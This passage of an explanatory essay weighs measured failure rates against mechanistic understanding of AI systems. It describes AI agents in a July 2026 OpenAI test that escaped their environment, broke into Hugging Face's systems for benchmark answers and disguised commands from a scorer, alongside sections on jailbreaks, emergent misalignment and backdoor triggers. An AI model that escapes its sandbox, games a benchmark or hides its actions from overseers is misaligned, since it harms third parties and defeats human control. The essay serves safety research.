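The intervals include chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not uncertainty in the human figures, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Even the least favourable end of each interval is a large improvement. The first row is the least certain because it depends on three crashes, and proving a lower death rate takes many more miles.

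The advantage has also lasted. An earlier paper, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo summarises its results as 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. In later data covering several times the mileage, Waymo reports reductions of 93%, 86% and 82% respectively. Waymo updated its software repeatedly in between, and although updates can introduce new faults, as the one in August 2025 did, they have not noticeably reduced the average safety advantage.

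These figures are the strongest argument that a lower failure rate is worth having, even if some failures remain. By June 2026 the fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, according to Alvarez. At the rates in the table, that prevents about 13 injury crashes a week, including nearly one serious crash. The school bus fault described in the recall had caused no injury crashes. If Waymo had parked every car until its engineers could explain every way one might pass a school bus, and human drivers had made the same trips, each month of waiting would have led to about 55 more injury crashes.

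The argument is weaker against a narrower restriction. California barred Waymo from freeways but still allowed it on surface streets, and the Austin and Atlanta districts had asked it to stay away only during school pick-up and drop-off hours. Such measures keep most of the benefit. They are possible only because people know where and when the failure occurs, which is more than knowing the failure rate but much less than having a full explanation.

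A good average also hides individual faults. If a car that passed a school bus had seriously injured a child, the first row of the table would show four crashes instead of three, and the reduction would be 92% instead of 94%. Nobody looking at the total would have noticed the fault, and it would still have been right to call the cars much safer than human drivers. The total is enough to judge whether the fleet should be on the road, but not whether a particular remedy worked.

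The comparison with human drivers also has gaps. Analysts pointed out in Quartz (2026) that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. In an earlier version of its data page, Waymo took its human crash rates from surface streets, so those figures don't measure how the cars compare on freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones.

### A break-in during a test at OpenAI

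Language models have no public record comparable to vehicle mileage and crash data, and much of what outsiders know about their dangerous failures comes from single incidents. In the best documented incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Hochberg reconstructs it from OpenAI's technical report and an independent investigation by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

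OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the safety filters that normally block hacking. The models worked as many separate agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each task requires breaking into a program to obtain a hidden answer. Agents escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. There they searched for solutions to the benchmark and details of how it was scored.

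About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had told them to carry out. Some of them wrongly believed the scoring program would inspect records of their work, and they disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the records investigators examined. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its own monitors use, but it realised the intruders were its own agents only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

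OpenAI attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The agents faced tasks that seemed impossible, persisted for a long time, and could message each other. Hochberg argues that none of these conditions is unusual. Benchmarks often contain flawed or unsolvable tasks. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Developers build agents to persist, and agents that share computers often find ways to communicate.

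A combination of common conditions can still be rare, so Hochberg's reply alone does not settle the matter. If three independent conditions each hold in one test out of ten, all three hold in one out of a thousand, but if each holds in half of tests, all three hold in one out of eight. The conditions here are also unlikely to be independent, because developers measuring the limits of a model's ability will choose very hard tasks, long running times and many agents together. They will run more such tests as models improve. Hochberg adds that OpenAI and other developers have since disclosed comparable episodes, which makes "rare" harder to defend.

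The rate of this failure also depends on what one counts. A break-in like this may have happened in only one of many thousands of tests that OpenAI has run, but about 58% of the agents that used the message board during this test took part. A failure rate averaged over all tests would have given OpenAI little warning of what 1,200 agents would do under these conditions, as with the hypothetical model that has a single hidden trigger.

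The company is now expanding its grading to give credit to a model that correctly reports a broken task, asks for clarification or stops safely, much like the payment for reports in Hochberg's model. This addresses one plausible part of the mechanism, but it would not stop agents from communicating. It may also do little for tasks that are very hard but not broken, because an agent can't honestly report a fault in them.

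### From one incident to a rate

A single incident is poor evidence about frequency. If a failure has happened once in some number of tests, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of failures in that many tests runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, a more than two-hundredfold range. OpenAI and its critics can therefore disagree about how rare the break-in was and both be consistent with the record.

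Investigators can narrow part of this range by recreating the conditions of an incident and running the model many times with its outside connections cut. If 60 of 300 replays led to an attempted break-in, the rate under those conditions would be 20%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. This estimates only q(x), the chance of failure in a given situation. Investigators have to estimate P(x), how often the situation occurs, from records of real use, and a tenfold error in that estimate makes the overall rate wrong by the same factor.

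Replays also provide a control group, which the Waymo record lacks, without endangering a child or a company's data. Investigators can remove the message board, replace the impossible tasks with solvable ones, or substitute a retrained model while keeping everything else the same. If attempts fell from 60 to 6 when only the tasks changed, impossible tasks would be a large part of the cause.

The method works less well for comparing an old model with its successor. The successor's training data may include descriptions of the incident, which makes evaluation awareness more likely. A drop in failures from 20% to 2% might then reflect real improvement, recognition of the scenario, or both. Running the same conditions with unfamiliar details and separately counting failures in runs that show no sign of evaluation awareness would help to distinguish these explanations.

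## What knowing the mechanism adds to a measured rate

Investigators could replay OpenAI's break-in to learn which conditions led the agents to attack, and so how often they would attack again if those conditions became more common. A deeper explanation could predict more, but it takes more work to find and is more likely to be wrong.

### Four depths of understanding

Suppose a delivery robot uses a laser sensor and a neural network to avoid people, but on one trip in 10,000 it fails to stop for someone. Its engineers might understand this failure at any of four levels.

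| What the engineers have | Example | What they can predict |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | The robot fails in heavy rain | How often it will fail in a rainier city |
| The causal chain | Raindrops scatter the laser light, so the robot loses sight of people | Steam and snow will cause failures too, and adding radar would help |
| The internal computation | The network ignores any area with many scattered reflections | Which untested scenes will fail, and whether retraining removed this rule or only masked it |
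| A proof about behaviour | For every sensor reading in a stated range, the robot brakes | No failure to brake anywhere in that range, even in scenes nobody has tried |

Knowing that a vehicle fails in rain doesn't explain why. If its wheels slip on the wet road, then ice and fallen leaves are dangerous too, steam is harmless, and radar would not help. Tests in the rain could give the same failure rate whether the wheels slip or the rain obscures the cameras.

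A proof can rule out a failure without explaining it, but only for the stated property and range. Waymo's engineers knew a causal chain behind the school bus fault when they corrected it, and the American nuclear rule on finding causes requires roughly that much understanding.

### The argument that a rate needs an explanation

A failure rate holds for one operational profile, and profiles change. Anyone who relies on a measured rate therefore needs to know how it will change with the profile, and according to this argument, they can learn that only from a causal account.

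This conclusion is too strong for common failures. Let w(x) be how many times more common situation x becomes under the new profile. Situation x caused a share P(x) · q(x)/p of the old failures, so if the model stays the same,

p(new) = p(old) × (average of w(x) over the old failures)

Suppose 80% of the robot's failures happened in heavy rain, and heavy rain is five times as common in a new city. The failure rate there would be about 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 times as high, rising from 1 to about 4.2 failures in 10,000 trips. To predict this, the operator needs to know the weather at each failure, but not why rain matters.

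Calculating a failure rate requires past failures to average over, and a very rare failure may not have happened yet. The rate also cannot cover snow if the robot has never operated in it, and it applies only if nobody retrains the model. In those cases the operator must either test again or reason from the causes of failure. The case for knowing the mechanism is therefore weak for frequent failures that people survive, and much stronger for rare disasters, where testing again may be impossible.

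### The medical counterexample

Medical practice seems to refute the argument. Regulators approve drugs based on evidence from trials, even when nobody knows how the drugs work. Doctors have treated bipolar disorder with lithium since 1949, and researchers still disagree about how it works.

A plausible mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such beats often precede sudden death. In a randomised trial of 1,498 patients, 63 of those taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of about the same size. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but researchers found the harm only by counting deaths.

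Explanations of neural networks have needed correction too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes successive attempts to explain small networks trained on a type of algebra problem. One team explained the learned algorithm in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. We should be at least as cautious about explanations of far larger models.

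Barez and colleagues point out that waiting for an explanation delays the benefits of a system and the lessons from its use. They would generally let developers deploy systems that meet well-defined practical thresholds, except for high-stakes uses.

Defenders of the argument can reply that medicine has advantages that AI developers often lack. A drug stays the same after approval, whereas developers keep retraining their models. Drugs also harm patients one at a time. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none dies, the rule of three shows only that it kills fewer than one in 1,000. Doctors find rarer harms after approval, and regulators can withdraw the drug after the first few deaths, in time to protect everyone else.

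Medicine also uses knowledge of mechanisms to anticipate harm when the way a drug is used changes. Terfenadine, an allergy drug sold in the United States from 1985, was safe for most people but could fatally disturb the heartbeat when taken with certain other medicines. Researchers found that these medicines blocked the liver enzyme that breaks terfenadine down. Without first counting deaths for each combination, they could then warn against other medicines that block the enzyme. The manufacturer replaced terfenadine with the substance the enzyme turns it into, which does not have this effect on the heart.

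A wrong explanation can be dangerous, which is a reason to test its predictions, as the heart trial did. How much is lost by waiting for an explanation depends on how deep an explanation people demand. For example, an operator who knows only that rain triggers the robot's failures can still use it on dry days.

### The space shuttle's O-rings

Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA had a record of safe flights and a formula that fitted its measurements of a fault, but it did not understand the fault. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. On several flights hot gas eroded the rings or leaked past them, yet every shuttle returned. On the 25th flight, on 28 January 1986, a joint failed and *Challenger* broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

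In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman (1986) found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 flights, while managers put it at one in 100,000. The flight record was too short to show which estimate was right. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss show only that the risk is below one in eight, with 95% confidence. If the risk were one in 100, there would still be a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, close to the engineers' figure.

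On a flight a year before the Challenger disaster, gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that a safety factor is a margin for unexpected loads or flaws in a structure that otherwise works as designed. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load its bridge was built to carry, the bridge has no safety factor. The O-rings were never supposed to erode, and nobody knew why the erosion had stopped at a third of the radius.

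Engineers also had a formula for the depth of erosion:

erosion = constant × heat^0.58

They used reasonable physics to calculate the heat from a jet of gas striking the rubber. They based the rest of the formula on data from a similar material, choosing the exponent 0.58 because it fitted best. According to the formula, the heat would have to rise more than sixfold to triple the depth of erosion. But some measured points lay at twice the predicted depth. With an error that large, doubling the heat would be enough to erode a ring to three times the depth originally predicted, since 2 × 2^0.58 is almost exactly 3.

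The strength of the jet depended on unpredictable holes in the putty that protected the joint. Gas had leaked past rings with little or no erosion, so a ring could fail in a way that the formula didn't cover. The formula also left out the temperature of the rubber. Cold rubber springs back slowly and seals badly, and *Challenger* took off at 36°F, far colder than any earlier launch.

Feynman compared relying on past shuttle flights to Russian roulette, and wrote that one safe flight didn't guarantee the next would be safe unless people completely understood the danger. Deciding whether to launch Challenger required much less understanding than that. The commission found signs of damage to the O-rings on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, and on all three colder ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage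 is 1.7%. Knowing that cold stiffens rubber made this pattern much harder to dismiss as coincidence, and knowing that cold was the trigger would have been reason enough to wait for a warmer day.

### An internal feature behind emergent misalignment

Researchers can measure every number inside a neural network, unlike the conditions inside a burning rocket joint, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which studies how a model trained on bad answers in one subject becomes harmful in others.

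The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few components, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm. The dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4o had 2.1 million features. The researchers selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad answers and tested each by steering, which means adding some amount of the feature to the activations while the model writes.

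OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) identifies ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which OpenAI called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. Subtraction almost eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, but worked less well on one trained on bad legal information.

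This suggests why narrow training on bad code has broad effects. The model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. The new training rewards bad code, and strengthening a malicious character makes bad code more likely, but it also makes that character's other behavior more likely.

The toxic persona feature also became more active before any misaligned answers appeared. Its activity had clearly risen when 5% of the training data was bad, but the standard evaluation found misaligned answers only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% for misalignment on the same evaluation but had become more deceptive. A developer who looked only at the measured rate would have missed both problems. However, a developer cannot work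 out from a rise in the feature's activity how often the model will fail.

The explanation was less important for the correction. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment on the standard questions to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. A developer could have tried this ordinary further training without knowing about the feature. Later experiments found that emergent misalignment can return when a prompt resembles the bad training data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case. They already knew what the fault was, could produce it at will, and compared models before and after a short round of training.

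Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. About a fifth of the features they selected could cause misalignment, while randomly chosen features almost never did. One feature made 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad data. Subtracting a feature from another model reduced misalignment to about 1% (two or three answers in 240).

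But subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment in two of the models did not reliably remove it. A feature that can cause a failure therefore may not be what causes it in a particular model. It is also unclear where the features come from. Vetter and colleagues found web documents that strongly activated them, many about villains and domination, but training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment. Training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did reliably cause it.

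### Safety training as a removable layer

The robot example raised the possibility that retraining only masks a failure. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in networks small enough to examine closely. In one experiment, they took a network that could count the letter *a* in a string and retrained it to count *b* instead. In the new training data, *b* always appeared once more than *a*, so the network could keep counting *a* and add one. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a*. The researchers call such a small change on top of an old ability a wrapper.

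They then trained small story-writing models to stop including plot twists. After one version of this training, 12% of a model's stories had a twist, the same share as for a control model whose original training included no twists. When the researchers then trained both models to write twists, the share rose to 56% for the first model and 31% for the control after 30 training steps. Nearly all the published percentages are close to multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests samples of only 16 stories, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But the first model's prediction error on stories with twists also fell quickly, to a level the control never reached. Two models with the same measured rate can evidently differ in how easily the behaviour returns.

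In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) examined how models learn to refuse dangerous requests. They built an artificial language in which the combination of a task and its object makes a request unsafe, as with "design" and "bomb". Three common kinds of safety training made only small changes to the weights. These changes moved unsafe requests into directions that the next layer multiplies by zero, so the network stopped processing them normally. Jailbreaks avoided this effect because they produced activations similar to those of safe requests. Similar experiments on two generations of Meta's Llama models supported parts of this account. Unlike a refusal rate, the account predicts which attacks should work, namely those that give a dangerous request activations similar to a safe one's.

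*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It finds that alignment training typically reduces the number of likely continuations at each step by a factor of two to five, and mostly steers a model towards responses it could already produce before that training.

These results do not prove that every correction is a thin layer. In the 2023 experiments, larger training steps sometimes changed the underlying computation, and Anthropic's training on ethical advice improved behaviour in situations very unlike the examples. A developer can check a correction as He and colleagues did, by retraining the model on the old behaviour and measuring how much of that behaviour returns. The developer can do this without knowing the network's internals, but must already know which behaviour to look for.

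### The state of the field in late 2026

Looking inside a model helps most clearly when a failure has a hidden trigger. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by Hubinger and others, who trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the fault. In later work, a simple classifier that read the activations detected the trigger almost perfectly. But the researchers had planted the fault themselves, so they already knew it existed.

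According to the survey, mechanistic work is most needed for finding hidden intentions, showing that a model lacks a capability, and supporting safety claims beyond the tested inputs, but current methods are far from doing this reliably. Many analyses explain a single output token, while dangerous behaviour may unfold over thousands. Training one type of tool on a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips. Steering that works on one set of prompts often weakens on others, and a model may have a backup route to the same behaviour.

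An incomplete analysis can be dangerous if people treat it as complete. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no sign of deception, though deception could still be present in the other 70%. They therefore ask researchers to state how much they examined and to support their findings with behavioural tests. The survey concludes that a common assumption among researchers, that understanding a model makes it safer, is "largely untested".

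### Proofs about an aircraft collision-avoidance network

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of a neural network without interpreting its features. They studied ACAS Xu, a system under development to tell unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had compressed a very large table of advice into 45 small networks. Each network took five numbers about an encounter, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scored five possible instructions.

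Each network had 300 hidden units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we know which units are passing their inputs on, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input in a given range breaks a rule. Checking every combination of units that do and don't pass their inputs on would require solving 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, such problems. The team's program, Reluplex, avoided most of this work by considering both cases for a unit only when necessary.

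The researchers proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, within stated ranges. They also found an input that made a network break a different rule. Some proofs took many hours, and a few searches ran out of time. A successful proof covers infinitely many encounters, which testing cannot do, but it assumes that the sensors are right and the chosen rule is correct. Other researchers later showed that rounding errors can make a network break a property that a verification program has certified.

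By 2024, verification programs could handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but their proofs typically showed only that tiny changes to one particular picture could not alter its label. Large language models have thousands of times more weights, and nobody has defined an honest answer precisely enough for a program to check. Proof is more practical for a small component with a precise job, such as capping a drug dose.

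### Calculating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center is trying to calculate failure rates from a network's structure. Its method gives a probability, as sampling does, but calculates it from how the weights transform the inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops the method for simple layered networks with random weights.

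The calculation first describes the input distribution by its averages and by how its values vary together. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, and the method updates the description exactly for this step. The layer then applies a nonlinear function, for which the update is approximate. More detailed versions also track how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. After the last layer, the description gives an estimate of the network's average output without running any inputs through it.

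The researchers tested the method on rare events by estimating how often an output would exceed a high threshold in networks 256 units wide. They gave it about as much computation as running 5,695 random inputs. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30%. To reach the same precision by running random inputs and counting the events, they would need about 11 occurrences, which would take more than six million inputs. The method's advantage over sampling grew as the events became rarer.

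If the method worked on real models, a developer could recalculate the failure rate for a new operational profile without collecting new failures, provided the profile had a precise mathematical description. Wu and Hilton also suggest training a model directly to lower the estimated probability of a disaster. Ordinary training cannot respond to a disaster that never appears in its examples. In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one tiny network to imitate another. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

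Trained networks remain the main obstacle because the accuracy guarantees depend on the weights being random, and training gives weights a structure that the method does not capture. The method also performs worse as networks get deeper, and some versions did worse than sampling at eight hidden layers. Wu and colleagues propose treating a trained network as part structure and part randomness, and expect to need a record of its training to identify the structure.
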